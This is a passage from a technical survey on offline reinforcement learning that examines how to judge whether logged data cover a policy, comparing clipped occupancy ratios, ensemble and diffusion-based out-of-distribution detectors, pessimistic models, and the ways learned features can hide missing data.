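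| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |

In every row, the standard error is about 32% of the mass kept, because each estimate depends on the same ten or so risky episodes. At a threshold of 10, the analyst can be confident that more than 80% of the mass is missing. At 50, the analyst can't tell from the log whether the missing mass is 0 or 0.5.

The analyst can choose the thresholds based on how many records are required. If the policy always visits some pair at a given step and the density ratio there is C, a log of n episodes contains about n/C records of that pair at that step. Requiring 100 records from 10,000 episodes therefore allows a ratio of up to 100, which is the product of thresholds of 10 for states and 10 for actions. This matches the minimum count of 100 used earlier to define the known region, except that the clipped occupancy keeps part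 of the mass when a pair has too few records. The log has a tenth of the required records of the risky action, so a tenth of its mass remains.

The split between the two thresholds also matters. In this example, a state threshold of 2 and an action threshold of 50 still keep a mass of 0.1, but a state threshold of 100 and an action threshold of 1 keep only 0.001. Low action thresholds are especially harmful in long episodes. With an action threshold of 1, the policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 loses 10% of its remaining mass at every step, leaving about 0.5% after 50 steps. A threshold of 1.2 would remove nothing. If the behaviour policy is known, the analyst can calculate the largest action ratio and set the action threshold just above it, as long as this doesn't require too many records. The state threshold then removes occupancy whose support has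 become too thin.

Huang and colleagues prove that changing the state thresholds changes the missing mass by at most the sum of the threshold changes over all earlier steps. They take this to mean that a slightly wrong threshold does little harm. But the missing mass is always between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if the changes add up to less than 1, and a change from 20 to 50 is far too large.

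Calculating the missing mass for a range of thresholds is more useful than using a single one. Raising a threshold can only increase the mass kept, and plotting the mass kept against the threshold gives a curve whose shape helps to distinguish thin data from absent data. For example, with the original log, the policy that goes right and then chooses the risky action 10% of the time keeps all of its mass once the thresholds reach 20. If the behaviour policy never takes the risky action, the curve levels off at 0.9. More data from the same behaviour policy would make the first result more precise but would not raise the second above 0.9.

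*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) extends the idea to processes without a fixed end. At each update, a learned classifier identifies the part of the occupancy that the data represent, and the method discards the rest. The total that remains again measures coverage. The classifier must closely approximate the correct rule for what to keep, because its errors carry over into the coverage measurement.

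### What the analyst must know about the behaviour policy

FORC needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities at each step, but not a record of how earlier actions were chosen. If the behaviour policy used information from earlier in the episode, the analyst can replace it with its average action probabilities in each state. The same averaging works for a log that pools several policies. When the probabilities are unknown, Huang and colleagues suggest estimating them by fitting a policy to the logged actions. This requires a class of policies that contains the right one.

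Errors in these probabilities change the estimated mass. Suppose all thresholds are 100 and the fitted policy gives the risky action a probability of 4% instead of 2%. Each risky record then gets half the weight it should, and the analyst would report a missing mass of 0.5 when nothing is missing. With a fitted probability of 1%, the estimated mass would be 2. A real occupancy cannot total more than 1, so a total clearly above 1 means something is wrong with the fitted probabilities or the regression. Such an error can also hide a real gap by bringing the total back near 1. The analyst should check the fitted probabilities against held-out records, especially for rare actions that the queried policy prefers.

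## Scoring single states and actions with neural detectors

Elliptical scores and clipped occupancies rely on features or function classes that the analyst trusts, and there may be none when the states are camera images or dozens of joint angles. The usual alternative is to train neural networks on the log and use them to compute an out-of-distribution score, a number meant to rise as a state-action pair becomes less like the training data. A detector flags every pair whose score exceeds a threshold.

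### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. Where the log has many records, all the networks must fit the same outcomes, so their predictions agree. Where it has few or none, each prediction depends on the network's starting weights and how it extrapolates, so the predictions tend to spread apart.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses this spread to identify the known region. It first defines an ideal "unknown state-action detector", which labels a pair known only if the model's next-state distribution is guaranteed to be within α of the true one in total variation. Without that guarantee, a pair counts as unknown even if the model happens to be accurate there.

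Nobody can compute the ideal detector, so the practical version trains four models of the dynamics and calculates their largest disagreement:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖,

where f_i(s, a) is the next state that model i predicts. It flags the pair if this number exceeds a chosen threshold. No theorem connects a small disagreement to a small α.

The members may share an error, which their disagreement does not reveal. Suppose model i predicts the true next state plus b + e_i, where b is the same for every member and e_i varies between members. The disagreement depends only on the e_i, so adding members does not reveal b. In the earlier heater-and-fan log, for example, every network might learn that the two effects add. They would then all wrongly predict a rise of 4 degrees for the untried combination.

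Small samples cause a similar problem. If all ten records of the risky action in the running example ended well, every network in the ensemble will predict a good outcome, although the accident rate could be as high as 26%. Training each network on a different random resample of the log doesn't help, because the resamples also contain only good outcomes for that action. Disagreement between the networks therefore can't distinguish ten records from 490 in this example, though it can distinguish ten from none.

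MOPO, another method from 2020, uses a different output of the ensemble. Each of its models predicts a mean and a covariance matrix Σ_i for the next state. According to Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, MOPO reduces the reward at each step by λ times

max over i of ‖Σ_i(s, a)‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the weight of the penalty. MOPO's theory calls for a penalty based on the model's error, but this formula measures how noisy the models expect the outcome to be. An action with thousands of records and unpredictable results gets a large penalty. An unlogged action gets whatever variance the networks extrapolate, which may be small.

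The standard deviation of the whole ensemble combines both ideas. For a single predicted number, its square is

(1/N) Σ_i (σ_i² + μ_i²) − μ̄²,

where μ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance predicted by model i, and μ̄ is the average of the means. This equals the average predicted noise plus the spread of the predicted means. Only the spread is meant to reflect missing data.

### Random networks and nearest neighbours

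Random network distillation scores state-action pairs without predicting the dynamics. It fixes a target network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the target's output on the logged pairs. The score of a new pair is the difference between the two outputs. Because the second network was trained only on logged pairs, this difference should be larger for pairs unlike them.

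The linear case shows how this score relates to the elliptical one. If the target is a weighted sum of features with independent standard normal weights, and the second network is a ridge regression, the typical size of the error (its root mean square over random targets) is

λ√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ).

With one-hot features and λ = 1, a pair with N records scores 1/(N + 1). The score is 1 for an unlogged pair, 0.09 for the risky action and 0.002 for the safe one, compared with elliptical scores of 1, 0.30 and 0.045. The order is the same, but the random-network score falls faster because its target is free of noise. A fixed output can be learned fairly well from ten records, which are too few for learning an accident rate.

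The score also fails to rise if the second network generalizes too well. In the linear case, once the log covers every feature direction, the second network matches the target almost everywhere, even at combinations nobody has tried. Nonlinear networks may also extrapolate accurately when the second has the same architecture as the target. A low score then shows only that the random function was easy to extrapolate, and the true dynamics might be harder.

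A nearest-neighbour score is simpler to interpret. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the average distance to the k closest logged pairs:

U(s, a) = (1/k) Σ d((s, a), (s_i, a_i)),

with k = 5. If the analyst knows how quickly the dynamics can change with distance, as in the earlier assumption with the constant L, the distance to a single neighbour gives a limit on how much the next-state distributions can differ. But the score stops counting after k records. With k = 5, ten exact matches and 490 exact matches both score 0.

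The result depends on the choice of distance d. Tennenholtz and Mannor illustrate this with a simulated building of four rooms. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, but an agent has to walk through other rooms to get from one to the other. For images, pixel-wise distances may mean very little.

One response is to measure distances in a latent space, which consists of the shorter vectors that a network computes from its inputs. However, similar inputs can have very different vectors. Tennenholtz and Mannor therefore define the distance between two latent points as the length of the shortest curve connecting them. They measure a curve's length by adding up how much the predicted next state changes along it. They also add the changes in the predicted variance, which makes curves through regions without data longer.

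In the four-room example, this distance roughly followed the walking distance, unlike the straight-line distance in latent space. Computing this distance took about five times as long as computing a penalty based on the predicted variance. Apart from these comparisons, Tennenholtz and Mannor judged their score by the rewards of policies trained with it. Those rewards improved clearly on simulated driving and less consistently on simulated robots. They didn't test how often the score identifies an unlogged state-action pair.

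### Reconstruction by a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. In DOSER, the method of Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, one diffusion model learns the logged actions for each state, and another learns the logged states. To score an action a in state s, DOSER adds noise and measures how far the cleaned-up action is from the original:

E(s, a) = ‖a − D(a + σε; σ, s)‖.

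Here ε is random noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, σ is the noise level and D is the trained network. The score for a state has the same form. D has learned to move noisy inputs towards the logged data, so it should approximately restore a logged action but move an unfamiliar one elsewhere.

Suppose drivers in some state steer to −1 or +1 with equal probability to avoid an obstacle straight ahead. A method that fits a single bell curve to the actions would treat 0, which leads into the obstacle, as the most typical action. The best possible denoiser maps a noisy action x to tanh(x/σ²), which is close to −1 or +1 when σ is small. At σ = 0.5, its average error is about 0.07 for the logged actions and 0.74 for 0.

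But the ranking depends on the noise level. At σ = 5, the noise hides which way the driver steered, so the denoiser returns something near 0 for every input. The error is then close to 1 for the logged actions and about 0.16 for driving into the obstacle, which reverses the ranking. The score also depends on the random noise draw. Even at σ = 0.5, the action 0 scores below 0.07 in about 3% of draws. Wang and colleagues draw the noise level at random and recommend using several levels. An analyst should also check that large noise levels don't dominate the average.

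Scores of this kind reflect how common an action is rather than how many records of it there are. In the running example, the risky action makes up 2% of the logged actions at B. If the log grew from 10,000 episodes to a million, there would be about 1,000 records of the risky action instead of ten, easily enough to estimate its accident rate. But its share would still be 2%, so we would have no reason to expect its reconstruction error to fall.

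Wang and colleagues found a close relationship between reconstruction error and rarity. On an artificial distribution with four clusters, the correlation between the error and the negative logarithm of the true probability density was 0.97. On data logged from a simulated robot, where the true density is unknown, the correlation with another network's estimate was 0.78.

### Testing scores against true errors

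Testing a detector directly requires cases where the correct answer is known. A simulator provides them, because the experimenter can set it to any state, take any action and compare the result with the model's prediction. Lu and colleagues tested several ensemble scores this way on HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated two-legged runner and one-legged hopper. Their logs came from D4RL, a widely used collection of benchmark data.

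In the first test, they trained models on one log and scored the state-action pairs in other logs, which came from different policies for the same robot. In the second test, which was closer to how models fail in use, they trained policies inside the models without any penalty, selected the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed each predicted state and action in the simulator.

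The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the squared error of the predicted next state. A value of 1 means the score ranks the predictions in the same order as their errors, and 0 means no relationship.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploited models | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
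| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The last score measures how much the models differ in the probability they give to a predicted next state. It performs poorly, so using an ensemble doesn't guarantee a useful score. The other three perform similarly to each other, even though MOPO's penalty doesn't measure disagreement. This is probably because the simulators are deterministic, so any noise the models predict reflects their own errors. In a noisy environment, the predicted noise would also include real randomness.

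On HalfCheetah, all three better scores did worse on exploited models than on other logs. This matters when checking a policy trained inside a learned model, because training favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates, and nothing in training discourages those actions when their score is also low.

Lu and colleagues also used the scores to detect the largest 1% of errors. The three better scores had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92 to 0.93, which is the probability that a randomly chosen large error scores higher than a randomly chosen smaller one. But because large errors are rare, most flagged steps were false alarms. The average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are large errors, averaged over thresholds, was only 0.20 to 0.26.

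The same scores were worse at finding pairs far from the log. The ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.79 for detecting the most distant 10% of pairs, compared with 0.90 for the largest 10% of prediction errors. Some distant pairs had low scores because the models predicted them accurately. Those low scores are appropriate if the goal is to find where the model is accurate, but the experimenters could confirm the accuracy only because they had the simulator. With only a log, they could not have distinguished correct extrapolation from a mistake the models share.

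Wang and colleagues built a one-dimensional navigation task with positions from −10 to 10 and steps from −1 to 1. They compared their diffusion score with an ensemble of five dynamics models, dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network), and reconstruction by an older type of generative model. Only the diffusion score reliably separated logged from unlogged state-action pairs, and the ensemble often gave low scores to unlogged ones. But if the next position is the old one plus the step, the five networks could easily learn that rule and agree correctly about steps missing from the log. The experiment shows that the ensemble is a poor test of whether an action was logged, but not that its predictions were wrong.

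Wang and colleagues then measured detection on D4RL data. They took 5,000 logged state-action pairs and made an altered copy of each by adding random noise to its action. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on the logged pairs.

| Noise added to the action | Altered actions flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.964 |
| 1.0 | 97% | 0.998 |
| 5.0 | 100% | 1.000 |

The detector also flagged 43 of the 5,000 unaltered pairs, or 0.9%. In the first row, which is the most relevant to a policy that differs moderately from the behaviour policy, it missed 2,090 altered actions. These misses are hard to see from the AUC of 0.964, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Some may be harmless, since a small random change can turn one well-logged action into another. The experiment didn't measure how wrong the model's predictions were for the missed actions.

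Another test labelled whole logs as unfamiliar. Reconstruction errors were clearly larger on these logs than on the familiar ones, but the labels were rough. In one comparison, the familiar log came from a partly trained policy and the unfamiliar one from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies, so the familiar log probably covered many of the supposedly unfamiliar state-action pairs well.

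The DOSER paper also reports an experiment that combined the two kinds of detector. The experiment used five dynamics models and treated a predicted next state as unreliable if their disagreement exceeded its 99th percentile on the logged data. This affected fewer than 5% of the actions and did not noticeably improve the trained policies. The paper suggests that the dynamics model may generalize well to moderately unfamiliar actions, or that five models may be too few to show the uncertainty. Replaying the actions in the simulator, as Lu and colleagues did, would help decide between these explanations.

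### Ensemble size and independence

Adding models to an ensemble changes the scale of some scores. If the models' predictions of a single quantity are independent and normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 2.1 standard deviations for four models, 2.7 for seven and 3.5 for fifteen. A threshold on MOReL's disagreement score that suits four models will therefore flag too many state-action pairs with fifteen. Lu and colleagues found that scores based on a maximum shifted in this way, while the ensemble standard deviation hardly changed.

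Adding models to the ensemble didn't reliably make the scores more accurate. The best ensemble size depended on the robot, the log and the score used. In some cases, adding models improved the rank correlation with the true error but weakened the linear correlation. An analyst who changes the ensemble size needs to set the threshold again, even if the scores are better ranked.

Independence between ensemble members can matter more than their number. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies ensembles that predict a policy's value instead of the next state. Each member's training target is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Many methods give all members the same cautious target, based on the average of their values minus the standard deviation. With independent targets, each member uses its own estimate of the next state's value, and the analyst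 subtracts the standard deviation only at the end.

Shared targets can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. Suppose the network extrapolates between two state-action pairs, X and Y, so that raising the target that depends on Y by 1 lowers the prediction at X by 1. Before any values are passed back, the ensemble members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 at X and 1 at Y. The discount factor is 0.9.

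With shared targets, subtracting 1 from the value of Y raises the prediction at X by 0.9. Subtracting X's own standard deviation of 0.5 leaves a bonus of 0.4. With independent targets, each member's value of Y affects its own prediction at X. If the members' differences at Y are unrelated to their differences at X, the final standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.9²), or about 1.03, and the analyst subtracts all of it. Independent targets can't produce a bonus this way because a standard deviation is never negative.

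Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the corresponding formulas for infinitely wide networks. To test how easily the problem arises, they simulated logs of 25 records with linear models and random rewards. Shared targets produced a bonus for at least one pair in 221 of 1,000 simulations.

On mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, ensembles with shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 members, while ensembles with independent targets worked well. The two versions differed by two lines of code. With independent targets, going from 4 to 64 members raised the score from 47 to 73 on one log from the largest maze and from 58 to 71 on the other. On simpler running tasks, whose logs contain a narrower range of behaviour, the larger ensemble made no noticeable difference.

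Dynamics models don't have this problem, because their targets are the recorded next states, but they can still depend on each other if they share weights. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried several ensembles of value functions that save compute by sharing most of a network among their members, and found them unreliable on the mazes. The same risk applies to dynamics models. If the shared part gives an unlogged pair the same internal vector as a logged one, each member makes the same prediction for both, so disagreement between members can't be used to tell the pairs apart.

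### Returns as evidence about a detector

Most papers on these detectors train a policy with the detector's score as a penalty, then report the policy's return, or total reward, in the true environment. This is a weak test of detection. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on logs whose true rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On many benchmarks, these policies still did well, sometimes better than policies trained with the correct rewards.

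They attribute this to pessimistic methods favouring policies that stay within the data, and to benchmark logs often containing mostly sensible behaviour. For instance, if recording stops when the robot falls, a policy trained to stay within the log also learns not to fall. Even a crude score can therefore produce high returns if it keeps the policy close to such a log.

Lu and colleagues also found that the penalty that best detects model error may not be the one that produces the highest return. In a rollout from one of their Hopper models, the ensemble variance followed the true error most closely, but the highest-return settings they found on the same log used MOPO's penalty. They suggest that the shape of the penalty's distribution may matter as much as its accuracy. This is useful for training a policy, but not for deciding whether a given policy is covered.

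### From scores to a verdict on a policy

A detector scores one state-action pair at a time, but coverage depends on all the pairs the policy visits. To assess coverage, the analyst can reuse the earlier simulation for estimating the exit probability, replacing the minimum count with the detector. The analyst runs the queried policy in the learned model, scores each pair, stops each run at the first score above the threshold, and reports the fraction of runs stopped. The steps at which runs stop are also useful. If all runs stop at step 40, the policy is covered before then, which may be enough for someone who plans to use it only briefly.

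MOReL's pessimistic model applies the same rule to the policy's value. A flagged pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the run can never leave and where every step earns a reward of −κ. With an ideal detector, a known starting distribution and κ equal to the largest possible reward R_max, Kidambi and colleagues prove that

value in the pessimistic model ≤ true value + 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)².

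The bound holds for any policy, but the last term can be large. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, that term is 19,800α. The total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so even α = 0.001 allows an excess of about 20, a tenth of the range.

The pessimistic value can also be far too low. In addition to the error above, the shortfall can be as large as

(2R_max/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^T],

where T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair. The expectation is a discounted exit probability, in which late exits count for less. For a policy that always exits after 100 steps it is about 0.37, which allows a shortfall of 73. A low pessimistic value may therefore mean either that the policy is bad or that it leaves the known region. The fraction of runs stopped helps to tell these apart.

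In experiments on four simulated robots, Kidambi and colleagues found that the value in the pessimistic model followed the true value during training and never exceeded it by much. This was a fairly demanding test, because training would have steered the policy toward any overestimated state-action pair that the detector missed. The practical detector can work well on such tasks, even though the theorem doesn't cover it. But its threshold was adjustable, and an analyst with only a log can't check the threshold against true returns.

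False alarms add up over a run. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags 1% of logged pairs by construction. If flags were independent and each run stopped at its first flag, 63% of 100-step runs would stop, even under the behaviour policy. DOSER uses the 80th percentile for some narrow logs, and at that level 89% of runs would stop within ten steps. These thresholds may be suitable for penalizing individual actions during training, but not for counting stopped runs.

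An analyst can apply the detector to complete logged episodes held out of training and count how many contain at least one flag. This gives a baseline for the behaviour policy without assuming that the flags are independent. If the detector flags 60% of held-out episodes and 65% of the queried policy's runs, the 65% is weak evidence of a gap in coverage.

### Missed pairs

Missing an uncovered state-action pair is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, because the simulation continues from a next state that the model predicted without supporting data. Networks trained on a log tend to predict states that resemble it. For example, Hansen and Wang's model generated the walls of a training maze in an unfamiliar one. Later pairs can then score low, which makes the whole run appear covered.

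In the three-step variant of the running example, the unlogged risky action may lead either back to A or to the unlogged state C. If the detector misses that action and the model predicts A, the third step looks very well covered even if the true next state is C.

The earlier bound on the exit probability needs an extra term for such cases. Let p̂ be the fraction of runs that the detector stops, apart from sampling error. Let m be the probability that a simulated run reaches a missed pair before any flag, and ε the largest model error at the remaining unflagged pairs. The true probability p of reaching a flagged or missed pair within H steps then satisfies

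p ≤ p̂ + m + Hε.

With p̂ = 0.03, m = 0.2 and Hε = 0.1, the true probability could be as high as 0.33. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error in p̂ but does not reduce m, which can't be determined from the log.

Detection experiments give only a rough idea of the gap between the fraction of runs a detector stops and the fraction that leave the log. Suppose each run of a policy includes one unfamiliar action of the kind in the first row of DOSER's test, and these actions are spread over many different state-action pairs. The detector would stop about 58% of the runs, although all of them leave the log. If every run instead goes through the same pair, the pair's score will be similar each time, so the detector may stop nearly all runs or nearly none. A detector that stops none of 10,000 runs may therefore be misjudging the same pair in every run.

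DOSER's second diffusion model offers some protection because it can flag a predicted next state that looks unfamiliar. But DOSER also uses the prediction to select which unlogged actions to encourage. It classifies an unlogged action as beneficial if the predicted next state passes the state detector and has at least as high an estimated value as the state predicted after the best logged action. This may help in training a policy, but in a coverage check it would approve an action based on an outcome that no record supports.

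The guarantees for DOSER assume that the dynamics model is close to the truth at every state-action pair, including unlogged ones, which is what a coverage check would need to establish. Wang and colleagues also tested poor models by replacing the fully trained dynamics model with versions saved after a tenth or a fifth of its training. The resulting policies were worse, and on one of two logs they could do worse than policies trained without predicting the next state.

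### Ordinary actions in the wrong state

A policy can also fall outside the data's coverage by combining a state and an action that each appear in the log, but never together. For example, a driving log may include many sharp turns at parking speed and many hours at motorway speed, but no sharp turns at motorway speed. A detector that scores speed and steering separately would not flag such a turn.

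Scoring the state and action as one vector is better, but the state can outweigh the action. Suppose the state has 100 coordinates, the action has one, and the nearest logged state differs by 0.1 in each coordinate. The distance between the states is then 1. If the action ranges from −1 to 1, changing it by 1, half its range, raises the total distance only to 1.41. A single action coordinate also has little influence on the output of a random network if the network gives every input coordinate weights of the same typical size.

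DOSER's action model avoids this by taking the state as given and scoring only how unusual the action is in that state. The score is reliable only in familiar states, because the network has never learned which actions go with unfamiliar ones. The analyst therefore also needs the state score, and should stop a run if either score is too high.

Shuffling held-out records so that each logged state gets an action from another state tests whether a detector uses the combination of state and action. The shuffled and original sets differ only in how states and actions are paired. Some shuffled pairs will be well covered by chance, so a good detector shouldn't separate the sets perfectly. But if the two sets' scores look the same even though the logged actions clearly depend on the state, the detector can't find combinations that are missing from the data when the state and action are each common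 in it.

An action that is normal for its state can still lead to states outside the data later. Li and colleagues give the example of logs that someone stopped recording early, perhaps because an accident was about to happen. Every recorded action is then familiar, but the log doesn't show what follows the last one. Scoring the policy's actions only at logged states would miss this, so the analyst has to simulate the policy forward.

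The state detector should also be trained only on the states where records start, so that it has a chance to flag the final state of an interrupted episode. That state appears in the log as a next state, but no record starts there. A detector trained on all the states in the log would treat it as familiar.

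## How learned features hide missing data

An analyst who writes a feature map by hand decides before looking at the log which differences between inputs matter. When the inputs are camera images or dozens of sensor readings, analysts usually take the features from a neural network trained on the log, often from its last hidden layer. The log then determines both the covariance matrix Λ and the differences that the features can express. If training has removed the difference between two kinds of input, no score computed from the features can show that the log is missing one of them.

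### When a feature map merges two actions

Suppose a trained feature map gives the safe and risky actions at B the same vector of length 1. All 500 or so records at B then add to Λ in the same direction, so with λ = 1 both actions have an elliptical score of about 1/√501.

| Log | Separate features | Merged features |
|---|---|---|
| Ten risky actions | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| No risky actions | 1 | 0.045 |

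With merged features, the score is the same whether the log contains ten risky actions or none. At a threshold of 0.1, the simulated exit probability of the queried policy falls from 1 to 0, so the analyst accepts a policy whose second step may be missing from the log. Nearest-neighbour distances and density ratios computed from the same features fail too, because they give equal outputs for equal features.

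Training teaches a feature map to separate two actions only if doing so lowers the loss on the logged records. If the records contain no risky actions, the loss is the same whether or not the map separates them from other actions, so the result depends on the starting weights and any penalty for large weights.

Ten records change this very little. Suppose the network predicts accidents, and one of the ten risky actions ended in an accident but none of the 490 safe ones did. Distinguishing the risky actions from the safe ones then lowers the average log loss over the 10,000 second-step records by only about 0.0004, and a mild penalty on the weights can outweigh that gain. If all ten risky actions ended without an accident, distinguishing them doesn't lower the loss.

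Partial merging is easier to detect. Suppose the log contains 500 safe actions with features (1, 0) and no risky ones, and the map gives the risky action a vector of length 1 whose second coordinate is 0.05. The risky action scores 0.067 with λ = 1, which is low enough to pass the threshold, but 0.50 with λ = 0.01. If the map has merged the actions completely, changing λ makes no difference. A very small λ also magnifies differences of 0.05 that come from irrelevant details such as lighting.

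An analyst can check how the feature map treats actions by feeding it the same state with the logged action and with the queried policy's action, then comparing the two vectors. This requires no access to the environment. States have no equivalent check because nobody has a list of the states missing from the log.

Four problems can make learned features misleading: feature collapse, using the same records to learn and score the features, features that suit only one policy, and simulated runs that drift back to familiar feature vectors. These problems need different remedies.

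### Feature collapse

The term "feature collapse" comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Feature collapse happens when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

They illustrate the cause with inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors. The best classifier ignores x₂, so its features need not change when x₂ is 1,000, although that value is a thousand standard deviations from the average. The training data would be the same whether x₂ is a medical measurement, in which case the analyst would want to know about such a value, or the temperature on a distant planet, which it is correct to ignore.

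Some training objectives actively favour collapse. Deep kernel learning trains a neural feature map together with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions become less certain away from the data. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trace its poor uncertainty estimates to a penalty in the objective,

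log det(K + σ²I),

where K contains the similarities between logged feature vectors and σ² is the noise variance. The penalty falls as the vectors line up with each other.

This penalty is closely related to the elliptical score. If similarity is the inner product of two feature vectors, the determinant equals that of Λ with λ = σ², up to a factor that doesn't depend on the features. In the running example with σ² = 1, the records at B contribute ln 491 + ln 11, or about 8.6, when the features separate the two actions, and ln 501, or about 6.2, when they merge them. The objective therefore favours merging unless separating the actions improves the fit enough to offset the extra penalty.

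Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether their uncertainty separated those photographs from pictures of house numbers. One method had an AUC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly. The same method had an AUC of 0.959 when it used a network designed to preserve distances. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preserving distances. But it does show that a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to whether its features have collapsed.

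Collapse is harder to avoid when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which, like the elliptical score, measures feature vectors using the inverse of a covariance matrix. The AUC for detecting the dogs was only 0.537, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

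Li and colleagues also measured how much of the failure a better score could fix. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used their features to train a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Even with the correct answers provided, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder test sets.

Other errors came from the choice of score. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions raised its AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made the score worse for others, so an analyst who doesn't know what data the log is missing can't know which directions to keep.

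The most relevant experiment for transition data uses LeWM, a model that is trained on logged control tasks and plans from images by predicting feature vectors. In *ATLAS*, Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) ran LeWM's planner on 200 episodes of each task. At every step, they measured the average distance to the 50 nearest of 1,500 training images, using features from different layers. They tested whether the distances over an episode's last three steps predicted failure.

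The experiment measured how well distance predicted failure of the planner. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the AUC was 0.76 with features from inside the encoder and 0.44 with the final vector used for planning. The final vector was also close to chance on the other two tasks, at 0.55 and 0.49. Information about unfamiliar states was thus present in the network but lost before it reached the layer that the planner used. Because the planner can fail in familiar states too, these figures are only indirect evidence about detecting missing data.

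LeWM already includes a safeguard against total collapse, which trains the planning vectors to follow a standard normal distribution in every direction. This keeps the vectors spread out, but it doesn't determine which states should be close together. It can also make the elliptical score nearly useless. If the n logged vectors match the target distribution exactly, Λ is about n + λ times the identity matrix, and the score of a vector z is

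‖z‖ / √(n + λ).

The score depends only on the length of z. LeWM's vectors have 192 coordinates and a typical length of about 14, so with 10,000 records a vector of that length scores about 0.14 whatever its direction. An unfamiliar state therefore goes undetected if its vector is of typical length.

Tight clusters of features aren't always harmful. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training term that pulls each class's features towards their average made unfamiliar images harder to detect. But the paper's own detector, which was more successful, scales all feature vectors to the same length, which earlier work had found to speed up clustering. Detection depends on where unfamiliar inputs land in feature space, and the tightness of the familiar clusters doesn't determine that.

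*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a way to check whether a feature map has collapsed unfamiliar inputs onto familiar ones. The analyst fits a density to the training features and compares the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two sets of densities don't overlap, the map has not collapsed them. The check requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. With a fixed log, the analyst can create some by holding out part of the log before training, but these may not resemble the data that is actually missing.

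### Learning and scoring features on the same records

The elliptical score measures the uncertainty of a regression if the features were chosen without using the outcomes. Features learned by training a network on the log don't meet this condition, even if the network hasn't merged anything important.

For example, suppose a log has 100 records with 50 features each, and the outcomes are pure noise with a variance of 1. If λ is negligible, a least-squares fit to all 50 features has an average squared elliptical score of 50/100 = 0.5 on the logged pairs. This matches the average squared error of the fit's predicted averages, which should all be 0.

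Now suppose a network reduces the 50 features to one, the fitted prediction itself. The predictions don't change, so their average squared error is still 0.5, the same as for an average of two direct records. But the average squared score falls to 1/100, which makes each prediction appear as reliable as an average of 100 direct records.

The remedy is to learn the features on one part of the log and fit both Λ and the final regression weights on the other. In the example, a regression on 100 fresh records would give the useless feature a weight near 0, so the typical error would be about 0.1, matching the score. If only Λ were refitted, the score would still be about 0.1, but the old weights would keep their much larger errors.

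Splitting the log leaves fewer records for each fit. If half of the running example's log is used to learn the features, about five risky actions remain for scoring, and their score rises from 0.30 to 0.41 when the features keep actions separate. Splitting doesn't separate actions that the features merge, and in that case the score rises only from 0.045 to 0.063, still well below 0.1. Each episode should be kept whole in one part of the split, since neighbouring records can be nearly identical.

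Few experiments have isolated this problem. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compares training an image encoder and its uncertainty estimator jointly against training the estimator on a fixed encoder. Joint training did better on most measures. But both versions used the same training images throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how separate records would have affected the results.

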